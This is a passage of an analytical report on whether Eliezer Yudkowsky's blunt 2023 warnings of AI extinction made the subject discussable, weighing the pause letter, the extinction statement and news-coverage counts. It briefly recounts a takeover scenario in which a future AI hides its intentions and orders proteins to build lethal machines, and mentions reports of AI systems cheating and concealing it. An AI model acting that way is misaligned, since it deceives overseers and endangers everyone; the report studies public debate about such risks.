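# Did blunt warnings of AI extinction make the subject discussable in 2023?

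## What was said, and what else happened, between November 2022 and November 2023

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. For about two decades, the people who took it seriously argued about it mostly among themselves, in books, on internet forums and at a few small institutes. The argument reached a mass audience in the first half of 2023, partly through Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. He told podcast listeners and magazine readers that if anyone built AI much smarter than people under anything like the conditions of the time, everyone would probably die.

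His defenders say that this plainness, unlike the careful warnings before it, drew mass attention and made extinction a subject that a journalist or a senator could raise without looking foolish. This claim, the attention defense, is hard to test because much else happened in the same months. OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4, Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began to speak about the dangers of the field he had helped to found, and the heads of the leading laboratories signed a warning of their own.

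### The Overton window

People who make the attention defense usually put it in terms of the Overton window, the range of ideas and policies that someone can voice in public at a given time without others dismissing them as absurd or extreme. Joseph Overton, a vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the mid-1990s. As his colleague Lehman (2009) recalls, Overton ranked all the possible policies on an issue, such as schooling, from the least government intervention to the most. At any time, only a run of neighbouring policies on that scale is politically acceptable. This run is the window, and it can shift in either direction, widen or shrink. After Overton died in 2003, Lehman built a presentation around the idea, which he named after his friend.

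Lehman says that politicians seldom move the Overton window themselves. They react to it, and policy follows political change, which follows social change. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window* quotes a similar definition, which sets the limit at what politicians "believe they can support and still win re-election". Brown writes on an Oxford ethics blog that Overton thought think tanks would gain little by pressing a policy that almost no politician will back, and should try to shift the debate until the policy stops being unthinkable. Defenders of the blunt warnings credit Yudkowsky with shifting the debate in much the same way.

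The Mackinac Center complains that people often misuse the term "Overton window", and talk about AI does stretch it. Overton had policies in mind, but in the AI debate the window usually also covers whether people can discuss the subject at all. Extinction might become a respectable topic for a Senate hearing without a worldwide ban on large AI systems becoming any more politically acceptable.

The window also does not measure what most people believe. Yudkowsky wrote in his opinion piece for TIME on March 29, 2023, that many researchers foresaw a catastrophe and that more of them dared to say so in private than in public. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its warning about extinction, the *Statement on AI Risk*. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought that AI threatens humanity's future.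 Yet the Center wrote in the statement's preamble that people still found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. Yudkowsky and the Center are interested parties, and "threatens humanity's future" is much vaguer than extinction. But their remarks describe a coherent situation, in which the worry is common and few people with a reputation to lose will state it.

### Three texts

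The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, put the date March 22, 2023 on its open letter, though the press took it up only a week later. Writing in Fortune on March 29, Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. (Counts from that week disagree wildly. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* gave over 1,800 on March 31; on the same day Akhil (2023), in *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*, the institute's newsletter, claimed over 30,000. Probably the institute was still checking names.)

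The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would then oversee. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. They said they did not want AI development in general to stop.

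The letter was much less definite about the danger itself. It referred to "profound risks to society and humanity", followed by questions about whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all jobs, build nonhuman minds that might one day replace us, or "risk loss of control of our civilization". The body of the letter contains neither the word "extinction" nor any estimate of probability, so a person could sign it without having thought about human extinction. Akhil summed up the message as a need for societies to have time to adapt, and listed bias, disinformation, autonomous weapons and environmental damage among the harms.

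Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. He wrote in TIME that he respected those who had and that a six-month pause was better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He said that many researchers, himself included, expected the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI in anything like current circumstances to be that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He meant this as the obvious outcome, not a remote chance. His reasons were that nobody knows how to make such a system care about human life, and that nobody can read what goes on inside the huge arrays of numbers that make up current systems. Engineers ordinarily learn from failure, he argued, but nobody would survive this failure to learn from it. He added that the field had taken more than sixty years to reach its present abilities, and that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably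 take at least half as long.

The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 30 is a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories held that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported more than 350 signatories. They included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader from Meta. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. The statement was short enough that someone who put the chance of extinction at one percent could sign it as comfortably as someone who put it at ninety, without the two having to agree on what anyone should do.

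"Literally everyone on Earth will die" and "risk of extinction" refer to the same event, but the speakers differ in how likely they say it is. Here, blunt messaging means public warnings that state extinction from AI as the expected outcome, without softening either the probability or the policy demand. A hedged warning calls extinction a possible risk that deserves attention, without saying it is likely.

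The line is clear enough for sorting the warnings, but those on each side of it differ. Yudkowsky's warning was conditional, since he allowed that people could in principle survive making something much smarter than themselves, given precision, preparation and new scientific insight. The pause letter was so hedged that it did not mention extinction, yet its signatories asked for a concrete step that would require sacrifice. The extinction statement contained the frightening word but no demand. Hedging did not protect its signatories from ridicule. In a post on the day of publication, which Goudarzi quotes, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, mocked them as "AI bros" shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias.

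### What Yudkowsky asked for

In the TIME article, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the long computations that produce the most capable AI systems, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He considered exempting systems that work only on biology and never learn from internet text, but said he would drop the exemption at once if it complicated matters. He also wanted states to shut down all the large clusters of GPUs, the specialised chips on which laboratories train their models. States would then cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a system, and lower the cap over the years because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. They would track every GPU sold and immediately sign agreements to stop the banned work from moving abroad.

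The piece then says that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, other states should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". It also says diplomats should state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers are "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

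Some readers misread this as a call to launch nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky answered them on Twitter, in notes that later reprints of the article include as addenda. He had in mind a conventional strike on a data center. If the data center belonged to a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate, he thought the allies should still go ahead, despite the risk that the other side would start a nuclear exchange. He added that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him.

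The article's wording supports him, but only on a narrow point. Readers who concluded that Yudkowsky would accept a higher chance of nuclear war to stop an AI project had understood him correctly. More careful critics had noted that most treaties, including the one against nuclear proliferation, bind only the states that sign them. He agreed that it is extraordinary for an alliance to announce that it will bomb non-signatories, but cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. Accused of preaching violence, he replied that every law ultimately rests on force, that lawful force differs from unlawful force, and that a writer who proposes a law should be frank about its consequences. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

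### The order of events

The first event was OpenAI's public release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025) describes it as the fastest-growing technology product up to that time. More than 100 million people were using it by January, according to Murray (2023), writing for the University of California. She also recalls that in February Microsoft's new chatbot told a technology journalist to leave his wife.

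| Date | Event | Who spoke | Kind of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | – | None: a product |
| February 2023 | Microsoft launches its Bing chatbot (February 7), which later tells a journalist to leave his wife | – | None: a product |
| February 20, 2023 | Bankless podcast | Yudkowsky | Blunt |
| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | – | None: a product |
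| March 22, 2023 (in the press from March 29) | Pause letter | Future of Life Institute and signatories | Hedged; extinction not named |
| March 29, 2023 | TIME article | Yudkowsky | Blunt |
| March 30, 2023 | Interview on Lex Fridman's podcast | Yudkowsky | Blunt |
| May 1, 2023 | The New York Times reports that Hinton has left Google | Hinton | Hedged |
| May 16, 2023 | US Senate hearing on AI | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Hedged |
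| May 30, 2023 | Extinction statement | Center for AI Safety and signatories | Hedged |
| November 1–2, 2023 | Summit at Bletchley Park, England | Governments, in a joint declaration on "catastrophic" harm | Hedged; extinction not named |

All the blunt entries are statements one man made within six weeks. Others were as blunt in 2023, but their audiences were smaller. The warnings from May onward were hedged, and came from people with far more standing in science, business or government.

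The podcast shows how hard the causes are to separate. Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, who host the cryptocurrency show Bankless, had wanted to do an episode on AI, and in the *Full Transcript* Adams opens the conversation with ChatGPT and its 100 million users. Yudkowsky told him that ChatGPT itself posed no danger because it was not smart enough. He worried about a later system, good enough at research to write its own successor. In the scenario he described, that system hides its intentions, emails instructions to laboratories that make proteins to order, and ends up with microscopic machines that kill everyone on Earth in the same second. The hosts dropped their agenda because, Hoffman said, it no longer seemed to have any point. In an introduction recorded afterwards, Adams advised listeners who were not ready for an existential crisis to skip the episode. He had not expected answers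 "so frank and so dire", and he compared himself to a patient whose doctor has just told him his illness is terminal. The hosts published the episode as Bankless' *We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023).

A chatbot thus created the occasion for a blunt answer that shocked people. Similarly, Yudkowsky wrote his blunt TIME article in reply to a hedged letter that was already making headlines. Within days a reporter had raised the article at a White House briefing, and coverage of extinction risk grew through the spring. But the Center for AI Safety also said in its preamble that it wanted to "open up discussion", which is the effect attributed to bluntness in the attention defense.

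The question is therefore whether journalists and politicians would have found it any harder to talk about extinction if Yudkowsky had stayed silent in February and March of 2023, or had hedged as the others did. This assumes that everything else stayed the same, including OpenAI's product releases and the letters that scientists and executives signed.

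## The argument for blunt warnings, and the objections to each step

Defenders of Yudkowsky tend to argue that he warned plainly of AI extinction, people listened, and now senators talk about it. This argument combines four claims that need separate support.

1. Blunt warnings drew more attention to extinction risk than hedged warnings would have drawn in their place.
2. The attention made extinction easier for other people to talk about in public, including people with reputations to lose.
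3. Because people could talk about it, governments, companies or individuals did things that they would not otherwise have done.
4. The gains were worth more than the costs.

Each claim compares what happened with a 2023 in which Yudkowsky kept quiet or hedged, so the events alone cannot establish it. Someone who is 80 percent sure that bluntness drew extra attention, and 80 percent sure of each later step if the earlier ones hold, should be only about 41 percent sure of all four (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Whether bluntness made extinction discussable depends only on the claims about attention and permission to speak, but all four matter to whether it was the right thing to do.

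### Candour for its own sake

Some people who speak bluntly about AI would keep doing so whatever the evidence showed. Connor Leahy, who heads the AI company Conjecture, and Gabe, who signs with only a first name, took this position in an open post to people who work on AI safety. They kept meeting people who thought that all progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, should stop. These people also thought a stop was infeasible, and feared that nobody would listen to their smaller proposals if they called for one. So they chose their words tactically, while avoiding outright lies. Leahy and Gabe call this lying too, and say people should be honest even if, as far as they can tell, honesty raises the chances of doom.

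One reader objected that hiding a belief may mislead people but is not a lie in the ordinary sense, and that promoting a second-best policy is not in itself dishonest. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it might pass, as long as she does not deny elsewhere that she would prefer $20. This seems right, and it means a speaker can hold back a good deal for tactical reasons without lying.

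Yudkowsky described his motives more as candour than as strategy. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in an interview the day after the TIME article appeared what the goal had been, since governments were unlikely to adopt such a treaty. Yudkowsky said there had been no "galaxy-brained purpose" behind it. It had seemed foolish and undignified to him not even to try to say what ought to be done.

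His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives both kinds of reason. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) described candid communication as a way to bring ideas into the Overton window and also as a good default. In its May communications strategy, MIRI (2024) wrote, "We do not want to shift the Overton window, we want to shatter it," and gave three reasons for its bluntness, all of which concern results. MIRI argued that other organisations already offer the watered-down message, that audiences know when someone is manipulating them, and that only the full message will move governments to do something as drastic as a worldwide halt.

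Of the two justifications, only the attention defense depends on the TIME article's effects. If historians found that the article had set back the cause it argued for, that defense would fail, but Leahy and Gabe could still say that Yudkowsky was right to publish it.

A third argument for plain speech is that nobody knows enough to steer public opinion by careful wording, so people might as well say what they think. A speaker would have to know which audiences matter, who will pass the words on and in what form, and how opponents will use them. This is a fair point against tactical hedging. But anyone who makes it should be slow to credit Yudkowsky with shifting the Overton window, because that requires the same knowledge of how speech travels. It is also easy to explain in hindsight how a taboo fell, and few people write about the bold statements that were ignored.

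### Attention

Blunt warnings drew coverage because they were novel. Editors had little interest in another expert who thought that AI carried risks, but they saw a story in a man who had worked on the problem for two decades and now said that everyone would die.

His critics describe the same mechanism less favorably. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, wrote in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* that coverage had grown into a competition of headlines. She quoted the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, on how a media panic turns into one-upmanship: "the more outlandish the claims, the better". Her example of the result was TIME's cover of June 12, 2023, which read "The End of Humanity".

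There is some evidence that Yudkowsky attracted a large audience. According to MIRI, his article got the most traffic of any page on TIME's site for a week. He told TIME (2023), for a profile later that year, that he had gone on the Bankless podcast expecting to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void". But people listened, he said, so he "doubled down on that". He then gave a TED talk and appeared on many more podcasts, including one hosted by Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman from Texas. One defender on LessWrong, a community blog, thought that being published in TIME was by itself a huge point in favor of his strategy.

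But TIME's decision to print him reflects one editor's judgement, and we have no comparison for the traffic figure. A hedged article by the same man in the same week, following a letter that was already in the news, might have drawn a tenth of the readers or nearly all of them.

Weiss-Blatt's own chronology suggests that AI could make headlines without blunt warnings. She puts the turning point in February 2023, when the New York Times published Kevin Roose's account of the Bing chatbot that tried to break up his marriage. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, called it one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history, and people read it because the chatbot behaved strangely, not because it forecast extinction. In May, the Times covered a hedged one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety under a headline about the "Risk of Extinction", but the statement was news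 because of who had signed it.

Yudkowsky had no such standing. He attended neither high school nor college, as TIME noted, and few editors outside his own circle were looking for his views. If he had been less blunt, he would probably have remained obscure. The claim about attention is therefore quite plausible for Yudkowsky himself, but much weaker for the subject as a whole, because by May people with far better credentials were raising it in milder words.

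Some of the attention Yudkowsky got was ridicule, beginning with laughter at the White House briefing where a reporter raised his article. People who share his fears complained that he came to long interviews without notes and seemed anxious or arrogant. One of them eventually begged him to stop appearing in public, over a debate for which he was offered $10,000, against an anonymous opponent who interrupted, yelled and swore. The complaint was that a reputation becomes more valuable as its owner becomes better known, and that a speaker without credentials cannot risk it on farces and steampunk costumes.

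Others found that his oddness made him seem sincere in a way that a polished spokesperson would not. MIRI appears to have partly accepted the complaint, since by May 2024 it was not trying to raise his profile further and hoped to find a second public face. But this is a criticism of the messenger, and someone more polished could deliver the same message just as bluntly.

### Permission to speak

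The attention from one man's interviews has to pass through other people before it can change what a senator can say. Defenders cite several ways this could happen.

According to agenda-setting theory, which communication researchers have worked on since the early 1970s, the news media influence which issues people think about more than what they think of them. Repeated coverage makes an issue seem important, and reporters then ask politicians about it. On this theory, even a column mocking the warnings does some good, because its readers learn there is a dispute about extinction.

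Someone who breaks a taboo in public can also make it easier for others to speak. People keep quiet about a belief when they expect to be the only one who holds it. If someone else states it in a national magazine and is still appearing on podcasts a month later, those people learn that others hold it and that the penalty for saying so is bearable.

Finally, radicals can make moderates look reasonable. A request for a six-month pause looks modest next to a demand to bomb rogue data centers. Researchers who study social movements call this the radical flank effect. But radicals can also make moderates look less reasonable if the public doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

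Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, has made the most sustained case that speaking plainly about extinction makes it acceptable for others to do so. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published in 2025, he argues that listeners will treat the idea as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker presents it as an obvious and serious threat. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI might improve itself and wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

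The essay's main evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Soares and Yudkowsky were about to publish. They asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. Well-known people with whom they had a remote personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, were also generous. Soares acknowledges that few of the celebrities they wrote to cold replied, and that most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment.

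This is decent evidence that by 2025 many serious people would publicly endorse a blunt book, but it is poor evidence about 2023. Soares reports in a footnote that a friend, who was surprised by the endorsements, said that courage that works in 2025 might not have worked two years earlier. According to the essay, some members of Congress also praised the book in private, but none would do so in public. This is awkward for Soares, because politicians behave that way when a subject is still outside the Overton window or only halfway in.

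One reader of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* on LessWrong objected that opinion in Washington had shifted "almost entirely as a result of AI capabilities getting better". Soares replied that better capabilities were only part of the cause. He said congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023, which was a large part of why he thought the world was ready for a book. He also said that stories of AI systems cheating and then concealing it had done as much as raw ability, and guessed that blunt people had caused more of the shift than cautious ones by taking such stories to politicians. On this account, the credit belongs to two years of private meetings rather than the headlines of early 2023, and outsiders can check very little about those meetings.

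Soares's idea of courage also differs from blunt messaging as this report uses the term. He wants people to name the problem that actually worries them, which they can do politely and with full allowance for disagreement. One commenter agreed with him about delivery but rejected the belief that AI will kill everyone, arguing that a person can say just as firmly that the threat is real and society should do more about it. A hedged warning can be courageous in this sense, so evidence that confident speakers do well is not yet evidence that predictions of near-certain death do well.

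Another commenter thought speakers should not treat a belief as obvious when their audience does not hold it, because listeners will wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots. Soares answered that he did not want anyone to condescend or pretend. He wanted people to stop getting sidetracked by arguments over whether the risk is 25 or 90 percent when both sides agree that companies are recklessly building something they do not understand.

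The discussion did produce one good argument against a certain kind of hedging. Philosophers call it "Pascal's mugging" when a swindler demands your money and promises or threatens something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. Most people have learned to ignore such appeals. A speaker who says that extinction deserves attention even if the chance is very small sounds like the mugger. Calling extinction the most likely way for the listener to die avoids this problem. But the argument applies only to hedges that make the probability sound small, and the extinction statement gave no probability.

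The more damaging objection is that famous people, rather than blunt warnings, made the subject discussable. By the middle of 2023 hardly anyone denied that the subject had opened up. Even the critics Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) began their reply to the extinction statement by calling this the year in which extinction risk "went mainstream", and noted that the British prime minister's office had taken it up. The dispute is over who was responsible, and MIRI's own account, surprisingly, supports the objection. In January 2024 MIRI wrote that developments "like the release of ChatGPT" seemed to have shifted the Overton window in many groups. It called the public statements of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio "pivotal", along with the one-sentence statement that the laboratory heads signed. The same update mentions the Bankless interview and the TIME article, but as evidence that the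 public was more receptive than MIRI had expected.

Against its own interest, the organisation gave most of the credit to a product and to people more eminent than its founder. It may have been modest or mistaken, but its account deserves some weight because it had every reason to credit him. Soares's essay supports the same conclusion. He suggests asking people who dismiss the danger what they think they know that the Nobel laureates, the laboratory heads and the most cited researchers do not. Yudkowsky could not have used that question in March 2023.

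His surprise can also mean that there was less of a taboo to break than he had thought. He told Patel that he had assumed a halt to AI had no popular support, until friends kept telling him that "normal people" outside the technology industry thought it a reasonable idea and were more willing to entertain it than those he had been talking to. If so, much of the public was ready before he spoke, and researchers, journalists and officials held the subject back by being cautious because they misjudged the public. A blunt speaker can still be useful in that case by discovering that people are willing to discuss the subject, but a hedged speaker who raised it would have discovered this too.

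### From talk to action

Politicians can discuss a problem for years without acting on it. MIRI is relying on elected officials' desire to please voters to turn talk into action, and expects regulation to become more likely as more of the public calls for it. It also thinks it is useful to have a worldwide halt under consideration, even if the halt is unpopular.

MIRI also asks for the whole halt at once because legislators compromise, and a modest proposal may be bargained down to nothing. It thinks they will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that the technology would kill their own children. A commenter under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a reprint of the TIME article, liked it for a similar reason, that it spelled out how huge a request the situation called for. The commenter added that readers of a technology forum had suspected the pause letter's signatories of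 losing a commercial race and wanting to hobble the winner, a motive that could not explain a call for every competitor to stop.

The best-documented dispute on this point is over SB 1047, a California bill. As Soares describes it, the bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters, some of them his friends, to say much more explicitly that AI threatens extinction and to write stronger rules. The drafters were more cautious, the legislature weakened the bill further before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

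One of the bill's drafters concluded that Soares's advice had been dead wrong, because the bill was slightly too controversial and might have become law if it had been watered down a little more. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He cited Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said that it would "entrench the tech incumbents". In Soares's view, both men saw AI regulation as interference with an ordinary young industry because nobody had made them see it as a defence against extinction. He also thought the bill's mildness looked suspicious, since people who truly expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports.

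Soares admits that he and his friend each read the veto as support for what they already believed, so it could not settle their disagreement. A commenter asked him who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it had it been stronger, since the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against it surely would not have. Soares replied that, as far as he could recall and allowing for hindsight, he had expected his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. This is a real concession, because the leading advocate of frankness expected it to lose votes in the short run on the one law where he could have tested whether frank talk leads to action.

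It is also unclear whether the message reached lawmakers. Gabriel Alfour, who started a campaign to brief politicians directly for the advocacy group ControlAI, thinks it largely did not. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), he writes that most policymakers and ordinary people have never heard of extinction risk from AI. He says think tanks worry about respectability and the Overton window as if people needed persuading, when the problem is that nobody has told them about the risk. This is a reason to speak bluntly, but it does not help the attention defense. If Alfour is right, most decision-makers still had not heard of the risk three years after the TIME article, despite the mass attention of 2023.

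Weiss-Blatt thinks the opposite, that the campaign succeeded too well. In Techdirt she traces its demands from the mass media, through lobbying, into politicians' talking points. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute took part in a Senate forum on AI, and Leahy proposed a global "kill switch" to the House of Lords. But she attributes the campaign's success to money. By her count, organisations in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good they can with their time and donations, had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014. If she is right about the outcome and its cause, governments acted because a funded network of institutes knew how to reach them, and Yudkowsky's bluntness made little or no difference. However, she treats the pause letter, the extinction statement and the TIME article as parts of one panic, so her account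 doesn't show what effect any of them had alone.

### The costs

The oldest worry about the downside of blunt warnings is that false alarms lead people to ignore later ones. Patel raised this with Yudkowsky within a day of the TIME article, asking whether a demand to stop now would waste the public's patience, since existing systems were not dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that nobody was calling the current systems dangerous. He said he did not know what the next generation would be able to do, and that by the time it arrived, AI might be so entrenched that a halt would be harder to call.

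Later in 2023, some people who took extinction seriously developed this worry in more detail. They thought dangerous AI was most likely more than ten years away, perhaps twenty or thirty. In that case, the public would spend years enjoying AI's benefits and suffering its ordinary harms, and by 2028 or so the warnings of 2023 would look silly, as would the politicians who had repeated them. The real danger might be approaching just then, when nobody wanted to hear about it. They proposed saying clearly that nobody knows when such AI will arrive, and avoiding needless quarrels with critics of AI's present harms, who might well be the ones who look right in five years.

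One reply was that if transformative AI were only a couple of decades away, AI would do such impressive things in the meantime that nobody would think the warnings foolish. The counterargument was that people would grow complacent if the machines were impressive but seemed harmless. Yudkowsky's prediction was conditional, so the passing of time alone cannot refute it, but audiences remember the claim that everyone would die and forget the condition.

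As of October 2026 this prediction has not come true, but its date has not arrived yet. The scenario also assumed that AI would come to look tame, which fits poorly with how quickly the systems have improved. In December 2025 the journalist Garrison Lovely, introducing a set of interviews for MIT Technology Review, wrote that it was "a weird time to be an AI doomer". The people he had interviewed, including Hinton and Bengio, were still worried, as the title of Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* suggests. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, still thinks we may have cried wolf by the time true AGI appears.

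A reader of MIRI's 2024 update saw another way MIRI could lose credibility. MIRI had told everyone that alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend, was extremely hard. If researchers seemed to make progress on it within a few years, whether or not the progress was real, MIRI and its friends might lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to their other warnings. Another reader replied that people ought to trust MIRI less if it turned out to be wrong about alignment. That is a good rule for judging forecasters, but it doesn't address the case where the progress is an illusion.

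Marcus also complains that talk of imminent, all-powerful AI worked as advertising. He says it made governments covet the technology and put unreliable systems to use in war, and that it fed the idea of a race with China. An older example is Elon Musk, who was alarmed about AI well before 2023 and responded in part by helping to found OpenAI. But most of the people who told governments that powerful AI was close had something to sell, while Yudkowsky was telling governments not to pursue it. If his listeners remembered only that AI would be powerful and forgot the warning, his campaign did some harm, but it was hardly the main reason governments wanted the technology.

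Weiss-Blatt forecast at the start of 2024 that the panic would provoke a backlash that year. Something like a backlash did follow. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the remarks by Cruz and Vance that Soares quotes show that leading Republicans had little patience for regulation. This was not quite the reckoning Weiss-Blatt had hoped for, because these politicians talked about China and incumbents rather than effective altruists and their money. Soares also notes that Vance did not dismiss the question when an interviewer asked him in 2025 whether the government could pause if AI were getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

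The philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued that people misusing AI would be able to do any given harm long before a rogue system could, that AI was already causing concentrated harm, and that the rules industry leaders proposed against rogue AI would "further cement their power". They believed that most signatories of the extinction statement thought runaway AI was still some way off, because it would require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. In that case, they argued, the signatories should put the urgent harms first. If the signatories instead thought runaway AI was close, the executives among them should shut down their data centers at once and hand everything over to governments.

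This argument applies to hedged warnings but not to blunt ones. Yudkowsky did call for the data centers to shut down, he had no company to protect, and he would have agreed that an executive who signs the statement and goes back to work is behaving strangely. The charge that talk of extinction crowds out everything else does apply to him. Experiments should settle whether it does, and the charge would be equally serious against a politer warning. Much of the case for delay also rests on the assumption that runaway AI must wait for an unforeseeable breakthrough, which is harder to hold with confidence after three more years of rapid progress.

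Defenders of blunt warnings are right that hedging also does harm. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares complains about advocates who mainly fear superintelligence but talk to members of Congress only about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. They use up the meeting without raising their main fear, and they may exasperate the same politicians when they come back a year later to say that everyone is going to die.

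How these harms compare depends heavily on how bad one thinks the situation is. If cautious advocacy is bound to fail, which has probability *p*, bluntness adds an amount *g* to humanity's chance of survival. If caution would have worked, bluntness subtracts an amount *c*. Bluntness is then worthwhile if *p* × *g* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*. If *p* is 99 percent, the gain need only be about a hundredth of the loss. If *p* is 25 percent, it must be more than three times the loss. Yudkowsky told TIME that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 99 percent, and someone who believes that has very little reason to protect their reputation for 2035. One of Soares's critics started from a risk of about 25 percent, and pointed out that at that level there are many possible futures that a careless campaign to stop AI would make worse. The two could agree on everything that happened in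 2023 and still disagree about whether the TIME article was a good idea.

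## What counts of news coverage show

If the blunt warnings made extinction easier to talk about, journalists should have written about it more often from the spring of 2023, and it should have made up a larger share of their AI coverage. Researchers who counted news stories from those months found that AI coverage of every kind grew enormously and focused somewhat more on danger. Extinction's share probably grew too, but it remained small.

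### The growth of AI news

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage in the six months before ChatGPT's release with coverage in the six months after. It covers the 18 of the 25 most-visited English-language news sites that don't require a subscription. Eight are American, five British and five Indian, and they include the BBC, Fox News, Forbes, People and the Times of India. The researchers searched these sites through Google for "AI", "ChatGPT" and "machine learning". After cleaning the results, they had 5,846 articles that mention AI, from May 31, 2022 to May 31, 2023.

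The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it, a 6.4-fold increase. These averages do not support the tenfold rise given in the paper's abstract. Forbes had covered AI more than any other site before the release, and its coverage grew more than sixfold, while BuzzFeed's only tripled. At Fox News, about 99 percent of the AI articles in the sample came from the second half of the period. The average number of AI mentions per article also rose, from 8.8 to 11.8, so AI was probably the main subject more often.

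AI was in the news long before 2023. In their review of earlier research, Ryazanov and his colleagues date the first big increase in coverage to around 2014 to 2016 and note that most studies found its tone favorable. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) cites more mixed findings in its literature review. One analysis of four outlets, including the New York Times and the Guardian, found that coverage had grown more critical, while another, covering six decades, found it mostly positive.

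*How the media is covering ChatGPT*, published in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports a count of mentions of "ChatGPT" by the Tow Center, a journalism institute at Columbia University. Online coverage began to climb steeply only in January and February 2023. Around then BuzzFeed announced that it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft built a chatbot into its Bing search engine, and Google announced a rival called Bard. Television stations started to run stories almost daily at about the same time, and they treated chatbots mainly as a business story. CNBC, a business channel, ran more stories than the cable news channels did. CNN and Fox News covered what chatbots might do to schools and jobs, and one Fox host called ChatGPT a "woke superweapon". Within six months the chatbot was getting about as much coverage as cryptocurrencies had in 2021, when the price of Bitcoin peaked.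 The Tow Center did not count mentions of extinction, so its figures do not show how much of the ChatGPT coverage was about that risk.

The best monthly figures come from Britain. For *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, Roe and Perkins (2023) collected 671 headlines about AI and chatbots from British news outlets between January 1 and May 30, 2023.

| Month in 2023 | Headlines | Change from the month before |
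|---|---|---|
| January | 38 | – |
| February | 133 | +95 |
| March | 127 | −6 |
| April | 178 | +51 |
| May | 195 | +17 |

More than half of the whole rise came between January and February. The Bankless interview appeared only on February 20 and can have had very little to do with it. The pause letter reached the press, and Yudkowsky's TIME article came out, in the last days of March, so April was the first full month after them. Headlines rose by 40 percent that month, which leaves some room for an effect of the warnings, though the figures cannot separate the TIME article from the letter it answered. (Roe and Perkins write of a fivefold rise from January to May in their results and a threefold rise in their conclusion. The totals give fivefold.)

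### How much of it concerned danger

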